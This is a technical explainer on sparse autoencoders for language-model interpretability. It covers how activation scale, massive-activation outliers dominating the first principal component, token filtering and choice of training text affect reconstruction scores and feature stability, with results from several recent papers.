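The $c^2$ in front doesn't change which solution is best, so training on the larger activations with a penalty of $\lambda$ is the same as training on the original ones with a penalty of $\lambda/c$. If activations are ten times larger at one layer than at another, the same $\lambda$ is ten times weaker there, and more features will be active.

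Dividing the error by the variance $V$ of the activations looks like a cure, but it reverses the problem. The variance also grows by $c^2$, so the error term stays the same while the penalty grows:

$$\frac{c^2\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{c^2V} + \lambda c\,\|z\|_1 = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{V} + \lambda c\,\|z\|_1 .$$

Now the penalty is ten times stronger at the layer with larger activations.

Suppose three orthogonal features have true strengths of 0.5, 2 and 5. With the plain loss, the best value for a feature of strength $a$ is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative, so only features stronger than $\lambda/2$ survive. Dividing the error by the variance $V$ changes the cutoff to $\lambda V/2$.

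| Loss | Activations | Cutoff | Features that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain, λ = 2 | original | 1 | 2 and 5 |
| plain, λ = 2 | ten times larger | 1 | 5, 20 and 50 (all three) |
| divided by variance, λ = 0.2 | original (V = 10) | 1 | 2 and 5 |
| divided by variance, λ = 0.2 | ten times larger (V = 1,000) | 100 | none |

Dividing the L1 term by the square root of the variance as well would make the loss independent of scale. A penalty on the number of active features has an effective strength of $\lambda/c^2$, unless the reconstruction error is divided by the variance, which makes the penalty's strength independent of scale. TopK has no penalty, so it keeps the same number of features at any scale.

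In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan tuned the L1 penalty $\lambda$ to get about 64 active features per token in each of eight language models. The penalty was 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B, 5.1 for GPT-2 and 11.9 for Gemma-2-9B. Activation size is probably only part of the reason for this sixteenfold range, since the models differ in many other ways. Whatever the cause, a reader can't tell from $\lambda$ alone how sparse an autoencoder is.

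### One number for all tokens, or one for each

The simplest remedy is to bring every layer to the same scale before training. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a fixed number to make their average squared length one. This let them reuse across layers the sparsity penalty and a setting that controls how the autoencoder learns its thresholds. After training, they folded the scaling into the autoencoder's parameters, so users can give it raw activations.

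Gemma Scope mentions a similar convention that sets the average length of the activations to the square root of the number of dimensions instead of one. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, that is 48. Both conventions are equally reasonable, but an L1 penalty chosen for an average length of one would be about 48 times too weak at a length of 48. A penalty on the number of active features, which Gemma Scope uses, would be about 2,300 times too weak. Anyone reusing a penalty therefore needs to know which length the activations were scaled to, not just that they were normalized.

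Dividing all activations by a single number also works badly when a few tokens have much larger activations than the rest. If 99 tokens have activations of length 1 and one has an activation of length 100, the root mean square length is about 10. Dividing by it shrinks the ordinary activations to length 0.1, which makes an L1 penalty ten times stronger for them than it would be without the outlier. Dropping outlier tokens therefore changes the scale of the tokens that remain. Lieberum and colleagues avoided some of this problem by leaving out special tokens before training.

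Gao and colleagues rescaled each token's activation separately, which would give the outlier in this example no more weight than any other token. This rescaling also removes the activation's original length from the autoencoder's input. To put a reconstruction back into the model, researchers have to save each token's original length and mean and restore them afterwards.

Delisle and Tan compared this recipe with plain training by measuring each model's next-token loss with the reconstruction in place. The recipe made little difference in GPT-2, where the loss was 4.13 against 4.11 for plain training, but it was clearly worse in Qwen-2.5-7B, at 2.66 against 2.50. Treating all tokens equally during training may be a poor choice if the model is much more sensitive to errors on some of them.

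### Where the outliers come from

Most tokens with very large activation norms have them because of massive activations, the extreme values that early MLP layers write into a few dimensions of the residual stream. Delisle and Tan cite 2024 research which found that these values can be nearly the same regardless of the text, and that they increase attention to the tokens that carry them. Such a token is an *attention sink*, a token that attention heads attend to by default.

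The activations of the outlier tokens all differ from the average in much the same direction, so that direction becomes the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variation. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for 5% of the variance in the embeddings, 59% at layer 2 and about 93% at layer 3. It stays near that level until the middle of the network and falls to 45% by layer 10. In untrained copies of the same model, it never exceeds about 5%. The severity of the problem can therefore vary greatly with the layer a researcher chooses.

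The models depend on PC1 to predict the next token. When Delisle and Tan replaced every token's value along PC1 with the overall average, next-token loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. But most of the models don't seem to store much about the text in PC1. Using the average for each token position instead restored Llama's loss to 2.60, so values based only on position were enough. Qwen was an exception, since its loss fell only to 4.44. On four text-classification tasks, probes limited to PC1 scored 38–40%, while probes on the full activations scored 79–86%. Removing PC1 from the full activations changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

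The model seems to need PC1, but Delisle and Tan use the word "content" only for what lies outside it.

### What the usual score leaves out

FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, divides the reconstruction error by the variance of the activations. To see how PC1 affects it, split each error into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the two parts add up. Let $E_1$ and $E_\perp$ be their averages, let $V_1$ and $V_\perp$ be the variance along PC1 and outside it, and let $w_1 = V_1/V$ be PC1's share of the total. Then

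$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{E_1 + E_\perp}{V} = \frac{V_1}{V}\cdot\frac{E_1}{V_1} + \frac{V_\perp}{V}\cdot\frac{E_\perp}{V_\perp},$$

which is

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} .$$

The usual variance-explained score averages how well the autoencoder reconstructs each principal component, weighted by that component's share of the variance. If the first component has 97% of the variance, all the others together count for 3% of the score.

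Autoencoders reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, since large errors there would be so costly. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of all error. Dropping that term gives a simple approximation:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}.$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 has 99.888% of the variance, so the fraction outside it, $1-w_1$, is 0.00112. The total FVU is 0.00037, which a paper could report as 99.96% of variance explained. But 0.00037 divided by 0.00112 is 0.33, so the autoencoder doesn't explain a third of the variance outside PC1.

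Here are the figures for nine models, all for middle layers and autoencoders with 64 active features:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.004 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.008 | 0.255 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.009 | 0.227 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.013 | 0.284 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.010 | 0.149 |
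| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.020 | 0.113 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.047 | 0.208 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 |

Of the nine autoencoders, Qwen's ranks best by the usual score and Gemma-2-9B's ranks worst. But outside the first principal component (PC1), Qwen's ranks worst and Gemma-2-9B's ranks above four of the others.

Qwen had a higher content FVU than Pythia-6.9B, but substituting its reconstruction raised next-token loss by less (0.115, compared with 0.238). A content FVU of 0.33 therefore doesn't mean that the model loses a third of its abilities. Variance is an imperfect guide to what matters for a model's predictions, both inside and outside PC1, but the total score is a worse guide because it depends so heavily on PC1.

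The image model DINOv2 is another example. PC1 held 96% of its variance, and the total FVU was 0.013. A version of DINOv2 with *registers*, spare tokens where the model can keep intermediate results, has no such outliers, and its total FVU was 0.428. That looks 33 times worse, but the FVU outside PC1 rose only from 0.343 to 0.441.

### The same dictionary, measured two ways

The scoring convention alone can hide or remove the gap between a dictionary's total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and its FVU outside the first principal component (PC1). For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that FVU outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total FVU when they measured both on raw activations. For the same dictionary, the ratio was 1.03 when they measured both on activations rescaled token by token, as Gao and colleagues had done.

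In the example with 100 tokens, the one token of length 100 contributes 99% of the total squared length on raw activations, but only 1% after the researcher rescales every token to length one. Gao and colleagues' published errors are therefore largely free of this problem, but someone who scores the downloaded dictionary on raw activations would bring it back.

Most of the other public dictionaries also look fine, with median ratios between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. The median was higher for a set trained on Pythia (1.49) and for Gemma Scope 2 (2.1). Ratios also varied within a set. For Gemma Scope's autoencoders at layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the ratio was 1.56, even though Lieberum and colleagues had left out the special tokens.

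This also means scores from different releases aren't comparable. The Gemma Scope dictionaries in this test had total FVUs of 0.12 to 0.29, hundreds of times higher than the Qwen-2.5-7B autoencoder's 0.0004, but many of them reconstructed the variance outside PC1 better than it did.

### Important features that don't recur

PC1 can also distort which features look important. Delisle and Tan trained TopK autoencoders on ten models, usually with five random seeds per model. To measure a feature's importance, they set it to zero and recorded how much next-token loss rose. They counted a feature as recurring if another run had a feature pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

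In seven of the ten models, the features that matter most to the model recurred across runs less often than the average feature. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for a random set of 50.

The reason is that an autoencoder can rebuild PC1 in many equally good ways. Suppose a token's activation is 1,000 units long and points exactly along PC1, in direction $v$. One feature that points along $v$ can reproduce it with a strength of 1,000. But so can two features that point only partly along $v$, such as

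$$d_1 = 0.5\,v + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_2 = 0.5\,v - 0.87\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. With a strength of 1,000 each, their $v$ parts add up to 1,000 and their $u$ parts cancel. TopK has no reason to prefer the single feature, as long as both solutions stay within the allowed number of features. Another run may choose a different $u$, and its features will then have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with the first run's.

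This also explains why such features look so important. If a researcher sets $d_1$ to zero, half of the PC1 signal disappears and 870 units of $u$ no longer cancel, so the model receives a large signal that was not in the original activation. To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside PC1. In four of the affected models, this removal alone caused 88–100% of the rise in loss.

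They call these partly aligned features "tiles". Each model had between 38 and 106 of them, around 1% of its active features, and at most 2.6% recurred in another run. A few other features pointed almost exactly along PC1, and these recurred every time.

An L1 penalty does distinguish the two solutions. In the example, the single feature has a strength of 1,000, while the pair has strengths that sum to 2,000, so the penalty favours the single feature. Consistent with this, 95–100% of the top 50 features recurred with a standard L1 penalty in all eight models that Delisle and Tan tested. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK in GPT-2 raised the figure from 6.4% to 94.9%, with less than a 1% change in sparsity and in reconstruction outside PC1. Gao and colleagues had good reasons to drop the L1 penalty, but it had also prevented a problem that few people had noticed.

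The added penalty needs careful tuning, however. Its weight was 0.3 in that experiment, but in another GPT-2 experiment with the same nominal weight, the autoencoder collapsed to 0.05 active features per token. A difference in the scale of the loss could cause such a collapse, although other training settings differed too.

The problem's apparent severity also depends on the kind of ablation. Delisle and Tan tried replacing the values of active features with values the same features had taken elsewhere, instead of setting them to zero. With no other correction, 83% of the top 50 then recurred in GPT-2 but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B, so zero ablation can't be the whole explanation.

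### Taking PC1 out

Delisle and Tan tried two repairs. The first, which they call *bypass*, removes PC1 before training. With $\mu$ as the average activation and $v_1$ as the direction of PC1, the autoencoder trains on

$$x' = (x-\mu) - \big(v_1^{\top}(x-\mu)\big)\,v_1 .$$

They then add PC1 and the average back to the reconstruction, so the rest of the model still gets the signal it needs. The second repair requires no training. It leaves any feature even slightly aligned with PC1 (the cutoff is a squared cosine of 0.01) out of the importance ranking, which excludes between 0.7% and 3.9% of active features.

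| Model | All features that recur | Top 50 | Top 50 with bypass | Top 50 after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 62% | 4% | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-2 | 47% | 6% | 73% | 78% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 6% | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48% | 6% | 100% | 95% |
| Pythia-160M | 49% | 13% | 83% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56% | 38% | 84% | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 40% | 95% | 91% |
| Pythia-70M | 47% | 48% | 81% | 82% |
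| Gemma-2-2B | 58% | 87% | 94% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 92% | 95% | 92% |

The problem was small in the two Gemma models even before any repair. They had the lowest PC1 shares, and their important features recurred more often than average. In Pythia-70M, important features were about as likely to recur as any others. The layer also matters. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 features recurred without repair.

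The number for Llama-3.1-8B also depends on which features Delisle and Tan ranked. It was 39.5% when they ranked every active feature, but 56% in a comparison that ranked only the 1,500 features with the largest activations.

Bypass also improved reconstruction. FVU outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% in the other models, and the damage to Qwen's next-token loss fell by 44%. Bypass has a slight advantage because it carries one extra number per token. When Delisle and Tan removed one feature to compensate, 99% of the gain remained in Qwen and 68–80% remained in three other models.

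Qwen probably gained so much because its ordinary autoencoder wasted much of its capacity. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen were at least slightly aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens, the number was one to three in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B but 27 in Qwen.

Delisle and Tan tested whether the repaired rankings gave more useful features by trying to make each model switch between "is" and "are". For a sentence with a singular or plural subject, they picked five of the top 50 features and replaced their values with those from a sentence with the other kind of subject. With the original rankings, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After they excluded the PC1-aligned features, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, and doubling the edit's strength raised those rates to 49%, 73% and 47%. In Gemma-2-2B, the edits worked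 about 65% of the time with any of the rankings.

Bypass doesn't help everywhere. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict where the feature would be active. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score for the top features rose with bypass from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on the four classification tasks, using 20 features at a time, changed by less than one percentage point on average in every model. A study that used autoencoder features only as inputs to a classifier would probably have reached the same conclusion with or without bypass.

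### Whitening

*Whitening* changes the scale of every principal component, not just the first. It measures how far an activation lies along each component and divides by the typical spread in that direction:

$$y_i = \frac{v_i^{\top}(x-\mu)}{\sqrt{s_i+\epsilon}} .$$

Here $s_i$ is the variance along component $i$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the formula from greatly amplifying directions with almost no variance. If $\epsilon$ were zero, every direction would have a variance of one after scaling. An error in a minor direction would then count as much as an error in PC1 that was equally large relative to the original spread in its own direction.

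But some of those minor directions may be noise, and an autoencoder has to use features on them that could otherwise represent directions with more variance. Delisle and Tan cite *Data whitening improves sparse autoencoder learning* (Saraswatula and Klindt, 2025), which found that whitening improved probes on individual features but made reconstruction less accurate.

Their own results for Qwen-2.5-7B show the same trade-off. Whitening reduced error outside PC1 by 39%, slightly more than the 38% for bypass at an equal budget, but it increased total error to 2.4 times its original level. With the reconstruction in place, next-token loss was almost identical for the two methods and lower than with plain training. A researcher who looked only at total FVU would have rejected whitening even though the model worked better with it.

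Whitening had less effect in other models. In GPT-2, it reduced error outside PC1 by 2% but made next-token loss slightly worse. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, error outside PC1 rose by 1%.

The value of $\epsilon$ matters too. Delisle and Tan set it to one ten-thousandth of the variance along PC1. In Qwen, all the other directions together have only about eleven times that much variance, so at most eleven of them can exceed $\epsilon$. For the thousands of remaining directions, $\epsilon$ makes up most of the denominator, so whitening divides them all by nearly the same number. Whitening therefore mostly shrank PC1 and a few other large components, which may be why it performed so much like bypass.

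### Tokens that never reach the autoencoder

Researchers can also discard outliers. *Qwen-Scope* removed activations with "extremely large" norms to make training more stable, but it doesn't specify a cutoff. It reports that these outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a sequence.

To find out how much this matters, Delisle and Tan scored six of the Qwen3-8B autoencoders with and without the largest activations. They tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. These are the results for the three autoencoders with 50 active features, where "filtered" means a cutoff of 10 times the median:

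| Layer | Total FVU, all tokens | FVU outside PC1, all tokens | Total FVU, filtered | FVU outside PC1, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.02 | 178 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 0.23 | 20.8 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

At layers 7 and 18, including sets with 100 active features, FVU outside PC1 was 92 to 220 times the total FVU with all tokens and about 1.03 times the total after filtering. Cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 all removed the same 0.8% of tokens at these layers, so not knowing which cutoff was used makes no difference there. The cutoff does matter at layer 30, where 5 and 10 removed 0.8% of tokens and lowered the ratio from 4.0 to 1.1, but 20 removed none and left the ratio at 4.0.

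It is hard to predict whether filtering will improve the total score or worsen it. With the autoencoders unchanged, filtering made the score much better at layer 7 and worse at layers 18 and 30.

An FVU of 178 means the autoencoder's squared error is 178 times what it would be if it always predicted the mean. Unlike the autoencoders Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, these autoencoders were probably never trained on outlier tokens. This is harmless if nobody uses them on those tokens, as when the Qwen team read features at the last token of a test question, but it is a serious problem for anyone who replaces the activations of a whole passage with reconstructions.

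Delisle and Tan demonstrated this by training their own autoencoders on filtered data. GPT-2's next-token loss was 5.32 with one of these in place, against 4.11 with an ordinary autoencoder, and Gemma-2-2B's was 3.77 against 3.04. Filtering reduced total error on the ordinary tokens by at most 1.5%, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it increased it. Users can avoid the higher loss by keeping the original activations for tokens that exceed the training cutoff, but only if they know the cutoff.

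### The first position and the BOS token

If all the outliers are at the start of a passage, a simpler rule is to exclude the first position and any special tokens. Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance the first principal component explained before and after excluding them, on passages of up to 128 tokens. For two models whose tokenizers normally add a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, they also ran the text without one.

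| Model | All tokens | First position and special tokens left out | Same, but with no BOS token in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 91% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | not tested |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 15% | 9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | not tested |

The rule works very well for Llama and GPT-2 but hardly at all for Pythia and Qwen, which also have massive activations at other positions. A lab that developed its procedure on Llama could apply the same code to Qwen and wrongly assume that it had dealt with the outliers.

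The last column shows why "we removed the BOS token" is ambiguous. If researchers give Llama a BOS token and then discard its activation, PC1 explains 3% of the remaining variance. If they leave the token out of the input and discard the first ordinary token's activation instead, PC1 explains 91%, apparently because Llama then produces massive activations at later positions. In Gemma, by contrast, PC1 no longer dominates when the BOS token is left out. These figures describe only the activations, not how much worse either model predicts text without the BOS token it was trained with.

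Padding can also interfere with excluding tokens by position. In Gemma, leaving out only position zero reduced PC1's share from 77% to 67%, and it had no effect with passages of up to 512 tokens. The tokenizer probably padded on the left, so position zero usually held a padding token, which the researchers had already excluded, and the BOS token came later. Excluding special tokens by name reduced PC1's share to 12–15%.

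The same choice affects the importance ranking. Delisle and Tan took their ordinary GPT-2 autoencoders and measured importance by the rise in loss at every position except the first. The share of the top 50 features that recurred went from 5.5% to 70%, with no retraining and no change to PC1. For GPT-2, then, most of the instability came from a single position in each passage. (Passage length matters here too, because shorter passages contain proportionally more first tokens.)

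### Similarity scores and a null result

Researchers had encountered a similar problem before sparse autoencoders became popular. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021), which Delisle and Tan cite as a precedent, showed that a few "rogue dimensions" can dominate the cosine similarity between two words' activations. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, although they have nothing in common outside the first dimension.

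Delisle and Tan's test for recurring features also uses cosine similarity, so it could have the same problem. Two features that both point mostly along PC1 would count as a match even if they differed in every other way. This could have inflated the 94.9% they got by adding an L1 penalty to TopK. To check, they removed PC1 from both features in each matched pair. For one pair of GPT-2 runs, the share that matched fell only from 96% to 88%, so most of the improvement was real.

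In some work, normalization makes little difference. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied features without running text through the model. They multiplied each feature's direction by the weights of the next attention layer to see which features would affect what a position attends to or how much attention it receives from other positions. A model normalizes the whole activation just before this step, so normalizing each feature's direction separately, as Liu and Deng did, is only an approximation.

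The calculation ranked features in nearly the same order with and without normalization for 128 attention heads across eight layers of Gemma-2-9B. The average rank correlation at each layer was between 0.90 and 0.99 for searching and between 0.88 and 0.98 for attracting attention. The paper describes its findings about attention as "qualitatively identical" either way.

Their check doesn't cover every measure in the paper. One of them, the entropy of the scores a feature gives to possible next tokens, is sensitive to scale, and without normalization its values clustered near the maximum with extreme outliers. The agreement on the attention results isn't surprising, though, because those conclusions depend on the order of the features rather than the size of their scores. The calculation also uses no activations, so no outlier token could distort it.

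## The training text: source, amount and deduplication

The choice of text determines which activations a researcher collects, before any scaling or filtering changes them. Many public autoencoders are trained on a model's activations on web text or similar general collections. Such an autoencoder can score well on the usual measures and still lack a good feature for something the model clearly represents.

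### One direction, two training sets

Chat models decline many harmful requests. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, cite 2024 research which found that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls this behaviour. To find this *refusal direction*, researchers average the activations just before the model's answer over a set of harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract:

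$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}} .$$

This gives a known answer to check autoencoders against. Later in 2024, a group of interpretability researchers used it to compare two training texts. They trained two autoencoders on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, one with text from the Pile and the other with text from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations with chatbots. Both autoencoders had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. The researchers wrapped the Pile text in the markers that the model expects around a user's message, so that formatting wouldn't explain any difference.

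Here are the standard scores:

| Training text | Test text | L0 | Loss recovered | Rise in next-token loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 97.11% | 0.280 | 80.81% |
| chat | Pile | 71 | 93.66% | 0.616 | 74.15% |
| Pile | chat | 75 | 95.07% | 0.502 | 75.42% |
| chat | chat | 57 | 96.18% | 0.390 | 81.16% |

Each autoencoder does better on the kind of text it was trained on. The gap on the Pile looks small in "loss recovered", the scale Gao and colleagues criticized, where setting the activation to zero counts as 0%. But the chat autoencoder raises the loss there more than twice as much as the other one does. On chat text, the two are only about one percentage point apart.

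Someone who tested only on web text would choose the Pile autoencoder. The refusal direction gives the opposite answer. If you pass the harmful and harmless activations through an autoencoder and subtract the averages, the offsets cancel, and the reconstructed direction is

$$\hat{r} = \sum_j \big(\bar{z}_j^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{z}_j^{\,\text{harmless}}\big)\, d_j ,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $\bar{z}_j$ is its average strength. The chat autoencoder's $\hat{r}$ pointed in a direction clearly closer to $r$. The researchers then kept only the $k$ features with the largest coefficients, refitted their strengths, and measured how much of $r$ was still missing. The Pile autoencoder needed more than 32 features to beat a single feature from the chat autoencoder.

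The top features also differed. The chat autoencoder's top two were active on the formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request, and its third was active on the same tokens after a harmless one. Of the Pile autoencoder's top three, only one was easy to connect with refusal, and it was active at the end of harmless instructions. Another was often active at the end of the assistant's reply, and the other on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

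The experiment used one small model and trained one autoencoder on each training text, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs. The gap between one feature and 32 is probably too large for that variation to explain. But the researchers chose refusal because it is a chat behaviour, so the result doesn't show that chat text is the better choice in general.

### Why a feature can be missing

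A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training favours those that reduce the average error most. A feature's contribution depends on how often it is active and how much it reduces the error when it is.

Suppose a feature for harmful requests reduces squared error by 10 units whenever it is useful, but it is useful on only one token in a million. It then reduces the average error by 0.00001. A feature for a common phrase might reduce the error by just 1 unit, but on one token in a thousand, which reduces the average by 0.001, a hundred times as much. If there is room for only one of them, the phrase feature is learned. If the text instead comes from chat logs where the harmful-request feature is useful on one token in 2,000, that feature reduces the average error by 0.005, five times as much as the phrase feature, even though the language model is the same.

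The Qwen researchers gave much the same explanation for their result. Text that mentions harm is common in the Pile, but harmful instructions are rare, and they suspected that the Pile autoencoder had learned a coarser feature for harm in general. They also cited earlier work at Anthropic showing that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries, but they hadn't tested whether a larger dictionary would fix the problem.

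So if a researcher looks through a dictionary and finds no feature for deception, say, the model may have no such representation, or the training text may have rarely called for one. A probe trained directly on the activations can help to tell these apart. If it reads the property easily, the information is there, and the autoencoder's text or size becomes the more likely reason for the missing feature. (The model might also spread the property over several directions, in which case more text wouldn't produce a single neat feature.)

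### The text or the model

A *base model* has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions. An autoencoder trained on a base model and web text could therefore fail on a chat model because either the text or the model is different.

The Qwen researchers trained two more autoencoders on the base model. The one trained on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the autoencoder trained on the chat model with the Pile, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model for this purpose.

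Galichin and colleagues separated the two effects on a larger scale, using three layers in each of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained autoencoders on the base models with 2 billion tokens of web-style text. Replacing the test text with chat logs raised the fraction of variance unexplained by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. Reconstruction hardly got worse for the Qwen2.5 models, perhaps because their base models had already been trained on a lot of conversation.

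They conclude that base autoencoders transfer well, and on average reconstruction error they do. But their own attempt to rebuild the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B shows what the average can miss. They ranked the base autoencoder's features by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and fitted the best combination of the top $k$:

| Number of features | Similarity to the refusal direction, features chosen in the chat model | Same, features chosen in the base model |
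|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

The similarity is a cosine, so 1 would be a perfect match. Even at 0.51, about 74% of the direction's squared length is missing. Galichin and colleagues emphasize the difference between the columns, which fits their view that further training makes existing features active in new situations. The low numbers in the better column are also consistent with the Qwen result, since these autoencoders were trained on web text. The researchers also trained autoencoders on chat text but used them only to compare reconstruction error, so it isn't known whether chat text would have helped in Gemma.

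### Different texts, different dictionaries

The refusal direction is only one direction. To see how much of a whole dictionary depends on the text, a researcher trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small with several public data sets in 2025 and counted how many features in one dictionary had a close match in another:

| Training texts | Features that match |
|---|---|
| the Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
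| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| the Pile and TinyStories | 11% |
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |

TinyStories is a collection of very simple stories, so its low overlap with broad web collections isn't surprising. The first two rows are more worrying, because many researchers would treat those data sets as interchangeable. For comparison, in dictionaries of 12,288 features, about 55% of features matched when only the random seed changed. Changing the type of autoencoder or its sparsity also reduced the overlap less than changing the text did.

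However, the same autoencoders reconstructed activations reasonably well on one another's texts. Two dictionaries can cover much the same space with different directions, so lists of features from two data sets may look quite different even when neither dictionary omits a large part of what the model represents.

Researchers can avoid choosing a data set by having the model generate the autoencoder's training text. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) prompted each model with only a BOS token, generated about 100 million tokens in most cases, and trained autoencoders on the result. They argued that outside text may be unlike anything the model has learned to handle, and that an autoencoder trained on it can learn features that reveal little about the model.

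In Pythia 2.8B, two autoencoders trained with different seeds on the model's own text shared 29% of their features. Pairs trained on each of three sets of instructions, which are unfamiliar material for a base model, shared between 13% and 22%. In Pythia 1.4B, the figure for the model's own text was 71.45%, barely above two of the instruction sets (71.38% and 71.34%) but well above the third (61%).

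The method had no advantage in stability over ordinary web text. In all five models Cho and colleagues tested, the share was lower for model-written text than for the Pile, and in four of the five it was also lower than for FineWeb, another web collection. They suggest that web text is already varied enough to cover what these models have learned. In Gemma 2B, the generated passages also began with a narrow range of tokens, covering just 0.4% of the vocabulary.

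Training on model-written text did better on another test. In five of seven models, it produced autoencoders with fewer features that are active on more than a tenth of random token sequences. The case for model-written text therefore depends on which failure a researcher wants to avoid, and the evidence favours broad web text for a stable dictionary.

### How much text is enough

Researchers often train autoencoders on hundreds of millions of tokens or more. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested whether that much data is necessary. They trained four types of autoencoder on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from each of three language models and compared each autoencoder with a version trained on 500 million.

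Reconstruction with 5 million activations was close to reconstruction with the full amount, and with 25 million it was usually very close. Probes on a single feature also did about as well with fewer activations. Scores for automatic feature descriptions rose in some settings and fell in others. By these measures alone, the extra 450 million activations would seem a waste of computing time.

But the features kept changing. Ghosh and colleagues paired each feature one-to-one with a feature in the 500-million version. They called a pair *shared* if the encoder and decoder both picked the same partner and both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

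| Activations | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the average number of active features over a batch instead of fixing the number for each token.

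Having the same partner does not by itself show that a feature and its partner respond to similar text. In one pair with medium similarity, the feature from the small run was active on medical words, especially about cancer, while its partner was active on mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, the two features had nearly the same description, both involving comparative words such as those followed by "than".

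The growth in shared features is clear, but it is hard to judge how far 28.9% is from the best possible result, because even two full-sized runs wouldn't agree completely. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features in one large dictionary recurred with a different seed. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. That would make matching easier.

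It is also unclear whether only the amount of data changed between the runs. Ghosh and colleagues write that they used each activation once and kept the number of training steps fixed. With their fixed batch size of 2,048, it is hard to see how both can be true of runs on 5 million and 500 million activations. If the smaller runs had fewer steps, some of the missing features may just have needed more training. The GPT-2 researcher made a similar observation during training, though, finding that about 70% of features matched between 100 million and 400 million tokens while the loss barely changed.

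Results depend on which activations are kept as well as how many. Ghosh and colleagues chose activations as far apart as possible instead of at random. With 5 million activations, this raised their average length by 29%. Automatic descriptions scored better in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. If a paper gives only the number of training tokens, readers can't tell how the activations were chosen.

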